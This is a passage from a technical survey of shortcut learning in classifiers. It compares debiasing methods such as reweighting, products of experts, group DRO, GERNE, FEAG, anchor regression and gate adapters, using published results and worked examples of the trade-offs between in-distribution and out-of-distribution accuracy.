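When networks all use the shortcut fully but differ in how well they detect the core feature, ID and OOD accuracy rise together, from 93.0% and 72.1% to 98.8% and 96.1%. When the core signal is fixed and reliance on the shortcut increases, ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls. Miller and colleagues mostly compared models of different quality, whereas Teney and colleagues compared last layers on top of the same frozen network. Setting c varies the reliance, as in the second case, so a straight line across thousands of models is poor evidence that changing c involves no trade-off between the two accuracies.

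### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

We would also expect a rising line if the OOD test set leaves the shortcut intact. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this objection to FMoW, one of Miller and colleagues' datasets. FMoW's test images are several years newer than its training images, but they do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to many popular benchmarks. Standard training often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on them, which is odd if they measure robustness to shortcuts. The paper attributes both this result and the rising lines to test sets that do not include harmful changes in a shortcut. On this view, the lines are real but provide little evidence about robustness to shortcuts.

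*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to averaging accuracy over the whole OOD test set. It introduces OODSelect, a gradient-based search for subsets of the test set on which the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy fails. The search found subsets, sometimes over half of the standard test set, in which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

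Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse on the images where the shortcut misleads. In a made-up example, half of a test set consists of ordinary photographs, and the shortcut misleads on the other half. A new model raises accuracy from 80% to 95% on the ordinary half but lowers it from 60% to 50% on the other, so average OOD accuracy rises from 70% to 72.5%.

A search for subsets in which the two kinds of accuracy are negatively related could find some by chance, so their existence alone is weak evidence of a real conflict. Chance is a less likely explanation given the subsets' size and the report that their examples are semantically coherent, meaning they share some recognisable content. A designer still has to judge whether future data will resemble such a subset or the whole test set.

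### What debiasing costs on the standard datasets

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for several methods on four datasets. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.1 / 68.1 | 92.3 / 57.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 88.9 / 69.9 |
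| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 87.2 / 70.1 |
| Li and colleagues' method (NSF) | 95.7 / 91.1 | 88.7 / 84.3 | 80.4 / 73.1 | 87.2 / 79.5 |

Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) minimises the loss on the worst group during training. DFR keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer on data balanced across the groups. NSF estimates what the average features of each class would be without the shortcut, then moves the features towards that average.

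DFR lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.1 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 20.3. On CelebA, average accuracy falls by 4.3 points and worst-group accuracy rises by 41.1. On CivilComments, average accuracy falls by 5.1 points and worst-group accuracy rises by 13.0. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rises by 6.6 points with no visible drop in average accuracy.

Whether these trades are worthwhile depends on the future data. If some share of that data comes from the group on which standard training does worst, and the rest resembles the training data, then on these figures DFR is more accurate overall once that share exceeds about 13% on Waterbirds, 9% on CelebA and 28% on CivilComments. The rarest group makes up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so the mixture would have to change considerably before DFR was more accurate overall. A designer who cares about the worst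 group for its own sake may still prefer DFR.

The table's caption lists a standard deviation over ten random seeds, but only the NSF row has one. The other rows appear to be copied from earlier papers, and without a standard deviation, differences of a point or two between them may mean little. Li and colleagues also fit part of NSF on the validation set. For Waterbirds that set is balanced, so NSF benefits from data in which the background does not predict the type of bird.

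The averages may also not all measure the same thing. The column heading is "i.i.d.", but Li and colleagues describe the figure as mean accuracy on the test set, and the Waterbirds test set is balanced. With a different type of network, a small vision transformer, NSF raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.8% to 96.3% and worst-group accuracy from 67.1% to 89.1%. The 5.5-point rise in the average would be surprising for ID accuracy but not for accuracy on a balanced test set.

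Li and colleagues report a much larger drop in average accuracy on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Standard training had 89.8% average and 31.2% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO had 78.9% average and 74.5% worst-group accuracy. The drop of almost 11 points in average accuracy is about three times the drop with group DRO on Waterbirds.

### SpuriVerse: shortcuts in vision-language models

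Each dataset above has one known shortcut, or one known type of shortcut, and is used to train classifiers for a single task. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from huge datasets whose shortcuts nobody has listed. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for these shortcuts by starting from models' mistakes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then screened these errors for possible shortcuts, and human annotators accepted 194. A person holding an umbrella in sunshine, for example, may lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present.

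Fifteen models current in early 2025 scored between 15% and 38% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. Some of this gap exists because the original questions were selected from those GPT-4o had answered wrongly.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on a small dataset. They split the data by type of shortcut, so the test cases involved shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data.

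| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B: shortcut questions | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B: shortcut questions | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original shortcut questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic shortcut images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic shortcut images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

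The synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen shortcuts, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Mixing in ordinary questions gave intermediate results on both measures. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of shortcut cases from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, accuracy rose on shortcut questions and fell on ordinary ones.

They suggest that the models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. That fits the log-odds formula, but there are other possible explanations. In the fine-tuning images the shortcut always points to a wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid the obvious answer, which corresponds to a negative c rather than c = 0. The shortcut images are also synthetic, while the ordinary ones come from the source benchmarks, and a model may lose accuracy just from adapting to synthetic images. A loss isn't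 inevitable. With the original questions, Qwen gained 10.4 points on unseen shortcuts and lost nothing on ordinary questions. However, the test set has only about 25 original shortcut questions, so one answer changes the score of a single run by about four points.

Fine-tuning on synthetic images would raise Qwen's overall accuracy only if shortcut questions made up more than about a quarter of the total. The annotators confirmed 194 shortcut questions among the 55,911 in the source benchmarks, or 0.3%. The true share must be higher, because the search covered only GPT-4o's errors, but it would have to be about 70 times higher to reach a quarter.

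### The conditions that produce a conflict

In the worked example with the weaker network, a shortcut that is right 70% of the time in training raises ID accuracy by 2.0 points but lowers accuracy by 2.1 points if the link disappears. At 90% the figures are 8.9 and 12.0, and at 99% they are 14.9 and 29.3. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar pattern with artificial shortcuts in medical data. Methods designed for changing data beat standard training significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong. In that case, models trained the standard way relied on the shortcut completely and scored below chance when the link flipped. Even then, the special methods scored far below a model trained without the shortcut.

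More data from the same distribution do not weaken the shortcut, because the correlation is a property of that distribution. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of responses.

**A weak or entangled core signal.** The better network in the table above gains only 1.1 points from the shortcut and loses less than two if the shortcut's link to the label disappears. Poor core signals may help explain the large trade-off on chest X-rays, although Li and colleagues did not test this. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex core features.

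If the core signal and the shortcut are entangled, removing the shortcut can lower OOD accuracy as well. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, where the shortcut is whatever identifies the dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on datasets left out of training changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and no remedy closed the 8.4-point gap of a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the directions in the network that identify the dataset gave the worst result, which the paper attributes to their overlap with the directions that indicate whether a prompt is malicious.

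ID and OOD accuracy can conflict when a shift weakens or reverses the shortcut's link to the label. A new camera or a later year can make every image harder to classify without changing q, and both accuracies then depend mainly on how well a model detects the core feature. If q falls but stays above 0.5, OOD accuracy rises with c at first and then falls, while ID accuracy keeps rising until c = 1. Teney and colleagues saw this rise and fall in OOD accuracy in some of their Camelyon17 networks. Once q is 0.5 or lower, every increase in c above zero lowers OOD accuracy.

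## Setting the strength of debiasing during training

A neural network has no separate shortcut term that a designer could multiply by c. What it has learned about backgrounds and what it has learned about birds sit in the same millions of weights. One way to change its reliance on the shortcut is to change its training: how much each example counts, which outputs the loss rewards, or which gradient updates the weights. Most methods of this kind have a strength parameter that the designer fixes in advance, and every new value requires a new training run. Comparing ten values with five random seeds each, for example, takes fifty runs. (The next section covers controls that avoid this.)

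### Reweighting

The simplest method gives less weight to training examples that a model can solve using the shortcut alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use it as a baseline. They first train a bias-only model, then train the main model with each example weighted by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the example's true label.

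Suppose a training set has 50 photographs of waterbirds and 50 of landbirds, and the background matches the label in 90 of the 100. A bias-only model that has learned this gives 90% probability to the label that matches the background.

- In the 90 ordinary photographs, b is 0.9 and the weight is 0.1, for a total of 9.
- In the 10 exceptions, b is 0.1 and the weight is 0.9, also for a total of 9.

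In the weighted data, the background predicts the correct label half the time, so λ(s) is zero. A model that fits these data well has c = 0.

Clark and colleagues use these weights as they are, but raising each weight to a power k adds a strength parameter. The odds that the background is right are then 9^(1−k) in the weighted data. This multiplies λ(s) by 1 − k, so c = 1 − k. At k = 0, all examples have the same weight, which is standard training. At k = 0.5 the reliance is halved, at k = 1 it is zero, and at k = 2 it is fully reversed. The calculation assumes that the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate and that the network doesn't memorise the training set. A large network can bring the loss close to zero on both ordinary photographs and exceptions, and then the weights make little difference.

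Reweighting also fails if the bias-only model is about equally unsure of every example. Clark and colleagues showed this on MultiNLI by adding a token to each example. The token named the true class only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled out one of the three classes. The bias-only model gave the true class a probability of about 50% in almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. On test data with random tokens, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%, while a product of experts reached 77.3%.

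### Products of experts

A product of experts trains the main model together with a fixed bias-only model. For each example, it multiplies the two models' probabilities class by class, rescales the products to sum to 1, and computes the loss from the rescaled probabilities. Training changes only the main model, which then classifies new data on its own. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) also proposed this method.

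With two classes, each training step pushes the main model's log-odds towards the true label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label. The table gives this value for the bird photographs.

| Main model's probability for the true label | Standard training | Product, background right (b = 0.9) | Product, background wrong (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
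| 80% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

At the start of training, the gradient from an exception is nine times as large as the gradient from an ordinary photograph, which exactly offsets exceptions being nine times as rare. He et al. derive the gradient at the two extremes for any number of classes. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives every class the same probability, the gradient is the same as in standard training.

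The log-odds formula explains why this works, since multiplying probabilities adds their log-odds. When the classes are equally common, the bias-only model already supplies λ(s), so the main model needs to supply only the core log-odds. Here too, a designer could raise the bias-only probabilities to a power k before multiplying. The main model would then need to supply the core log-odds plus (1 − k)λ(s), so again c = 1 − k.

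In Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin method, the main model learns this power for each example. If the power is 0, the combined prediction ignores the bias-only model, and if it is 1, the method is an ordinary product. But the main model can also learn the shortcut and set the power close to 0. To discourage this, they add a penalty, weighted by w, that raises the power. At w = 0 the method is plain learned-mixin, and larger values give the bias-only model more influence during training.

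The table compares these methods on two tests. In the first, a token added to MultiNLI indicates the true class in 80% of training examples, and the test data have either the same kind of token or a random one. The second test uses BERT, a language model from 2018, and compares results on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut, with results on ordinary MultiNLI data.

| Training method | Random token | Token as in training | HANS | MultiNLI |
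|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 86.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 82.7% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 81.3% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 84.0% |

A model that ignored the token would have the same accuracy in the first two columns. The gap between them is 17.1 points for standard training, 5.1 for the product and 0.9 for learned-mixin with the penalty, so the product removes most of the reliance. Plain reweighting did best on HANS, but Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs there, so the order of the methods may not be reliable.

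The penalty has a larger effect on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which each passage contains a misleading sentence that resembles the question. Without the penalty, the average learned power was 0.13, and the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 42.3 on the misleading passages and 80.4 on ordinary ones. With the penalty, the average power was 5.16 and the scores were 51.8 and 75.9. Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose w, and their values ranged from 0.005 to 2 depending on the task. A designer without such data would have little basis for choosing a value.

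A product can also overshoot. In another synthetic test, a second token showed whether the first was informative or random. The bias-only model saw only the first token, so it made confident predictions even when that token was random, and the main model learned to cancel them. Used alone, the main model gave the class named by a random token a probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% it would have given if it had ignored the token. This is an unintended negative c. Learned-mixin avoided it by setting the power to almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and to 1.91 on average when it was informative.

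### Softening the targets

Reweighting and products of experts discard some of the training signal, because the main model learns little from examples that the shortcut solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep every example but lower the confidence that the model should have in it. Their method, confidence regularisation, has three steps:

1. Train a "teacher" in the standard way and record its probabilities for each training example.
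2. Raise these probabilities to the power 1 − b and rescale them to sum to 1. As before, b is the bias-only model's probability for the true label.
3. Train a new model of the same design to reproduce the softened probabilities.

If the teacher gives the true label a probability of 95%, the new target is 57% when b is 0.9 and 93% when b is 0.1. The teacher's probabilities are unchanged at b = 0, and all classes become equally likely as b approaches 1.

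The bias-only model sets b for each example, so there is no overall strength parameter. Utama and colleagues count this as an advantage, since challenge sets often come without data for tuning, but it also means the designer can't adjust the strength. Multiplying every b by a number between 0 and 1 would allow some adjustment. If that number were 0, the new model would copy the teacher. Utama and colleagues tested this case separately and got 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 69.1% and 84.3% for the full method.

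The BERT model they started from scored 61.1% on HANS and 84.3% on MultiNLI. Their table therefore shows a gain of 8 points on HANS (they describe it as 7), with no loss of in-distribution accuracy. A product of experts scored about the same on HANS, 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. One likely reason for the difference is that softening never changes which class has the highest probability in the target, so a model that reproduced its targets perfectly would give the same answers as the teacher on the training data, only with less confidence.

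Confidence regularisation did reduce ID accuracy on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Almost 80% of the training examples can be classified correctly from word overlap alone. The bias-only model gave the true label more than 80% probability in 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% in MultiNLI, so most of the softened targets were close to uniform. Accuracy on pairs with the same meaning fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, accuracy on pairs with different meanings rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. A product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but its accuracy on PAWS pairs with the same meaning dropped from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with 91.0% for confidence regularisation. Neither method has a parameter for adjusting this trade-off between the two kinds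 of pair.

Divergence-based regularisation sets the strength of debiasing with a weight, w. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a standard model and finds the three tokens in each text that most influence its prediction. A bias-only model then reads only those tokens. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. The main model trains on the usual loss plus w times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart its predictions for the original and masked texts are. Setting w to 0 gives standard training, and increasing it reduces the masked tokens' effect on the prediction.

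DBR raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%, while its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%. The paper's comparison lists confidence regularisation at 67.7% and 83.9%, so five years of work raised each score by less than a point. The paper calls DBR the best method on HANS, but another method in the same table scored 68.7%. Li, Tang and colleagues used w = 1.5 for two tasks and w = 3 for the third. They report no results for other values, so it is unclear how smoothly w controls the classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

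### Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs to know which group each training example belongs to. It minimises the highest average loss in any group:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

The algorithm keeps a weight v_g for each group. At each step it multiplies each v_g by exp(η × the group's current loss), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network with each group's loss weighted by v_g. Groups with a high loss therefore gain weight.

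Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with 25% of the weight. The loss is 0.1 in both common groups, 0.3 for landbirds on water and 0.6 for waterbirds on land. With η = 0.01, after 500 steps at these losses, waterbirds on land would have 72% of the weight and each common group 6%. In real training, the loss of the heavily weighted group falls, and its weight stops growing once another group has a higher loss.

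η mainly sets how fast the weights react. At η = 0 they stay equal, which amounts to training on balanced groups. A very large η puts almost all the weight on whichever group is currently worst. Neither extreme is standard training, so η isn't a control over reliance.

Group DRO's objective fixes the trade-off, because it minimises the loss on the worst group alone, as if all future data would come from that group. In the worked example from the second section, worst-group accuracy is highest at c = 0, where the classifier is equally accurate whether the shortcut is right or wrong. A designer who expects exceptions to become only somewhat more common cannot express this in group DRO. Minimising a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst-group loss would allow it, but the designer would then have to choose the weight.

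Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO needs strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that fits the data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little worst-group loss left to reduce.

### GERNE: extrapolating between two batches

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, introduced GERNE, which controls the reliance with a single number, β. At each training step it draws two batches of examples, both with equal numbers from each class. In the biased batch, the shortcut is as common in each class as in the training data. In the less biased batch, its share is part of the way towards balance. If g_b and g_lb are the gradients of the loss on the two batches, the network follows

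g = g_lb + β(g_lb − g_b)

At β = −1, g_lb cancels out and only g_b remains, so the method is standard training with balanced classes. At β = 0, it trains on the less biased batch alone. When β is above 0, it goes past the less biased gradient, away from the biased one.

On average, this has the same effect as training on a batch with a different share of the shortcut. If a fraction α of a class has a given shortcut value, the shortcut has A possible values, and the less biased batch goes a fraction m of the way to balance, then the simulated share is

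α + m(β + 1)(1/A − α)

The table applies this to two kinds of bird, with 95% of each on its usual background and m = 0.5. The last column comes from the second section's formula for the best c, assuming that the network fits the simulated data well.

| β | Simulated share on the usual background | Reliance setting c |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 1 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.56 |
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
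| 2 | 27.5% | −0.33 |
| 3 | 5% | −1 |

β therefore covers the whole scale, but unevenly. The first half-unit lowers c by 0.44, while the whole unit from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.33. Above about 3.2 the simulated share would be negative, and the method no longer corresponds to any real dataset.

Asaad and colleagues tried four values of β, again with m = 0.5, on handwritten digits in ten colours, where 99.5% of each digit's images have its usual colour. At β = −1, the network did well on the usual colours and badly on the rest. Accuracy on rare colours and on a balanced test set improved at β = 0 and again at β = 1, which simulates perfect balance. Training became unstable at β = 1.2 and diverged above 1.22, the limit the formula gives for these data.

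A designer can simulate the same shares more simply by drawing rare examples more often. Asaad and colleagues argue that GERNE does better because its gradient is noisier, which may help the network find solutions that generalise. Their results are mixed. On the digits with 0.5% exceptions, GERNE with a tuned β scored 77.8% on the balanced test set and balanced resampling scored 77.7%, with standard deviations of about 0.9. On a set of faces where gender is a shortcut for age, GERNE raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.1%. But this is accuracy on the minority group alone, which should rise when the simulated data contain more of that group than a balanced set would.

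*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025), by the same three authors, applies GERNE to microscope images of tissue. They cut each image into patches and labelled a patch positive if it contained any tumour. Positive patches usually contain a lot of tissue and negative ones are mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue is a shortcut. To form groups, they called the amount of tissue "large" if it exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 10% and 3% of the patch.

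| Training method | Criterion for choosing the final model | Worst group, 10% threshold | Class average, 10% threshold | Worst group, 3% threshold | Class average, 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Class average | 63.8% | 93.5% | 48.9% | 93.5% |
| Standard | Worst group | 73.5% | 92.3% | 69.5% | 92.9% |
| GERNE | Worst group | 80.9% | 90.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% |

GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 points at both thresholds. It lowered the average accuracy of the two classes by 1.4 points at one threshold and 4.3 at the other, which is more than the "minor decrease" the paper describes. Selecting the standard model by worst-group accuracy had already raised that accuracy by 10 and 21 points, and it lowered the two-class average by at most 1.2 points. A designer with group labels for the validation data should probably try this selection method first, since it needs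 no change to the training method.

### FEAG: matching an estimated effect

The methods so far aim to remove the shortcut, either fully or partly. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, instead try to give the feature as much influence as it warrants. A film review that contains "8/10" is probably positive, so the rating is useful evidence when the rest of the text is ambiguous. Standard training may still give it too much weight, because people who give high ratings also write positive sentences, and the model can attribute some of the effect of those sentences to the rating.

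Their method, FEAG (feature effect augmentation), first estimates the feature's causal effect τ, which is the average change in the true label from adding the feature without changing the rest of the text. It starts with a trained model's estimate of τ and corrects it using the model's errors, giving more weight to texts in which the presence or absence of the feature is surprising. In a synthetic test with BERT where the true effect was 50 percentage points and few texts broke the correlation, the corrected estimate was off by 1.5 points and the model's original estimate by 17.4.

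The second step trains the classifier to show this effect. One way is to add a penalty to the loss for each example:

weight × [f(text with the feature) − f(text without it) − τ]²

A penalty weight of 0 gives standard training, and a very large weight forces the learned effect to equal τ. Setting τ to 0 makes the classifier ignore the feature. In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma use extra training examples instead of the penalty. They make these examples by adding the feature to texts that lack it, removing it from texts that have it, and, unless τ is 0, changing some of the labels to produce the effect τ. For example, if 60% of the reviews without a rating are negative and τ is 0.3, they would add a high rating to the reviews and change half of the negative labels to positive. This raises the positive share by the intended 30 points, from 40% to 70%.

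The table gives total accuracy, then the plain average of the four group accuracies. In the first dataset, the shortcut is an artificial word that Bansal and Sharma added to internet comments, which the model had to classify as toxic or not. In the second, the shortcut is the word "kill", and in the third it is a high rating in a film review.

| Training method | Added word | "Kill" | Film reviews |
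|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8 / 51.0 | 79.4 / 65.2 | 89.0 / 56.3 |
| Group DRO | 66.0 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 67.1 | 82.3 / 73.4 |
| FEAG, τ = 0 | 87.0 / 52.0 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 89.3 / 68.0 |
| FEAG, τ estimated | 87.6 / 52.4 | 79.7 / 66.3 | 89.4 / 63.4 |

Group DRO raised the group average the most on all three datasets, but it lowered total accuracy by 6 to 22 points. FEAG kept total accuracy within a point of standard training. On film reviews, it raised the group average by 7 points with the estimated effect and by 12 with τ = 0.

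On the comments with an added word, however, FEAG had very little effect, even with τ = 0. The model still scored 98.9% on non-toxic comments without the word and 7.5% on those with it. If it ignored the word, these figures would be much closer. A likely reason is that Bansal and Sharma gave the extra examples only a tenth of the weight of the original ones. The choice of τ can't matter much if the training barely enforces it, so a designer has to tune the weight as well.

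An estimated effect also inherits errors in the labels. In the toxic-comment data, the word "gay" had an estimated effect of 22 points, which Bansal and Sharma take as a possible sign of biased annotators. If so, matching that effect would preserve the bias, and τ = 0 would be the better choice.

### Anchor regression: strength tied to the size of the shift

For all the methods above, a designer finds the right strength by trial or by guessing what future data will look like. For linear models that predict a number, *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proves what the strength parameter protects against.

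The method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that comes from outside the system and shifts the other variables, such as the laboratory that ran a test. It splits the model's error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the part that is left. Training then minimises

E[(remaining part)²] + γ E[(part predicted from the anchor)²]

Suppose a test score equals the severity of a disease, y, plus an offset that depends on the laboratory. Severity and offset are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model predicts y as θ times the score, so its error is (1 − θ)y − θ × offset. The objective becomes (1 − θ)² + γθ², which is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + γ).

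| γ | Best θ | Squared error, offsets as in training | Squared error, offsets twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Very large | Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares, the regression counterpart of standard training. At γ = 0 it ignores the part of the error that comes from the anchor, which is ideal only if the offsets disappear. As γ grows, it eliminates any error that the anchor can predict, which in this example means not using the score.

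By the theorem, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of possible shifts. These shifts have the same directions as those the anchor caused in training, and their mean square is at most γ times as large. A designer who expects shifts up to twice as large as in training should therefore choose γ = 4. In the table, this choice raises squared error by 0.18 if nothing changes and lowers it by 0.45 if the shifts double.

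The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to classification. The proof relies on linear effects and on squared error separating exactly into the two parts, which the usual loss for classifiers doesn't do. A designer could code the two labels as 0 and 1 and fit them by squared error, but the guarantee would then apply to squared error, not accuracy. The guarantee also covers only shifts that add something to the variables, as the laboratories' offsets do, and swapping the backgrounds of waterbirds and landbirds may not be such a shift.

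The reasoning still applies. If the training data record a source of variation, such as the hospital, camera or year, and future changes will resemble it, the designer can use the size of that variation in the training data as a starting point for setting the strength of debiasing. Without such a record, the designer has to guess γ, just as with c.

### When debiasing removes the core feature too

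In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found that regularisation against shortcuts can also suppress causal features. A predictive causal feature is correlated with the shortcut in the training data, because both are correlated with the label. A penalty on everything correlated with the shortcut therefore also penalises the causal feature.

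In the same worked example, a strong penalty on any covariance between the classifier's score and the shortcut s lowers both ID and OOD accuracy. The core feature x and s have a covariance of 0.8 in the training data, so a classifier that uses only x incurs the penalty even though it ignores the shortcut. The score x − 0.8s avoids the penalty, but it uses the shortcut in reverse, with c = −0.73. Its accuracy is 61.8% on data like the training set and 77.2% when the shortcut has no link to the label, compared with 84.1% in both cases for a classifier that ignores the shortcut.

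In this example, penalising the covariance within each class instead solves the problem. Among examples with the same label, x and s are independent, so the penalty discourages the classifier from using s but not x. If the core feature and the shortcut are entangled, even this penalty will suppress some of the core signal.

Masking carries the same risk. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that the most influential word in "The movie I saw last night is so excellent" is "excellent", which is not a shortcut. When they masked the three most influential tokens in every text, instead of mainly in texts that looked easy to solve from the tokens alone, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.9% on MultiNLI and from 68.6% to 67.4% on HANS.

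A designer can check for this with a few training runs at increasing strength and a test set in which the shortcut has no link to the label. As c falls from 1 to 0, accuracy on that set should rise. If that accuracy starts to fall while ID accuracy is also falling, the method has either pushed c below zero or begun to remove the core feature. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is wrong helps distinguish the two cases, because it keeps rising when c is negative but drops when the core feature is disappearing.

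## Changing shortcut use after training

People may learn how reliable a shortcut is in new data only after deployment, when retraining is too slow or no longer possible. There are two ways to make a classifier's reliance on the shortcut adjustable at that point. A designer can build an adjustable part into the network and train it with the rest, or leave a trained network unchanged and modify its inputs or internal features while it runs.

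Much of this work comes from fairness research, where the feature to control is a protected attribute such as gender. A classifier can use such an attribute as a shortcut. For example, if most nurses in the training data are women, the word "she" helps to predict "nurse". But fairness papers usually measure how much information about the attribute a network retains, or how evenly it treats different groups, rather than its accuracy on data where the link between the attribute and the label has changed.

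### Gates between the layers

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in a series of blocks, and each block outputs a list of numbers for every word. In *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024) add a small network called ConGater after each block. ConGater computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every number in the block's output and multiplies the number by it. A gate of 1 leaves the number unchanged, and a gate near 0 nearly removes it. Ideally, the gates shrink the numbers that carry the attribute and leave the others unchanged.

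If the small network computes the value v for some number, the gate is

gate = 1 − log₂(1 + ω) / (1 + eᵛ)

The user sets the sensitivity ω to any value from 0 to 1. At ω = 0 every gate is 1, so the model runs as if it had no gates. At ω = 1 the formula becomes the standard sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Masoudian and colleagues call this family of functions the trajectory sigmoid.

| ω | Gate at v = −2 | Gate at v = 0 | Gate at v = 2 |
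|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

For a single gate, ω = 0.5 applies 58% of the full effect, since log₂ 1.5 = 0.58. The effect on the final prediction follows no simple formula, because each layer of gates acts on the output of the layers before it.

Training uses only the two extreme settings, ω = 0 and ω = 1. At ω = 0, the ordinary parameters learn the task. At ω = 1, those parameters stay fixed and the gates learn from the usual task loss and a second loss. The second loss comes from extra classifiers that predict the attribute from the network's features, and it trains the gates to make these classifiers fail. A designer can alternate between the two steps or add gates to a finished model and train only those. For BERT-Base, which has about 109 million parameters, the gates for one attribute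 add 7 million. Because the model never trains at a setting between 0 and 1, whether the intermediate settings work as intended has to be tested.

Masoudian and colleagues measured task accuracy and leakage, which is how well newly trained classifiers can recover the attribute from the network's features. The table compares BERT-Base under standard training and with gates at ω = 1.

| Task | Attribute (chance level) | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, gates | Leakage, standard | Leakage, gates |
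|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a biography | Gender (50%) | 84.6% | 85.0% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
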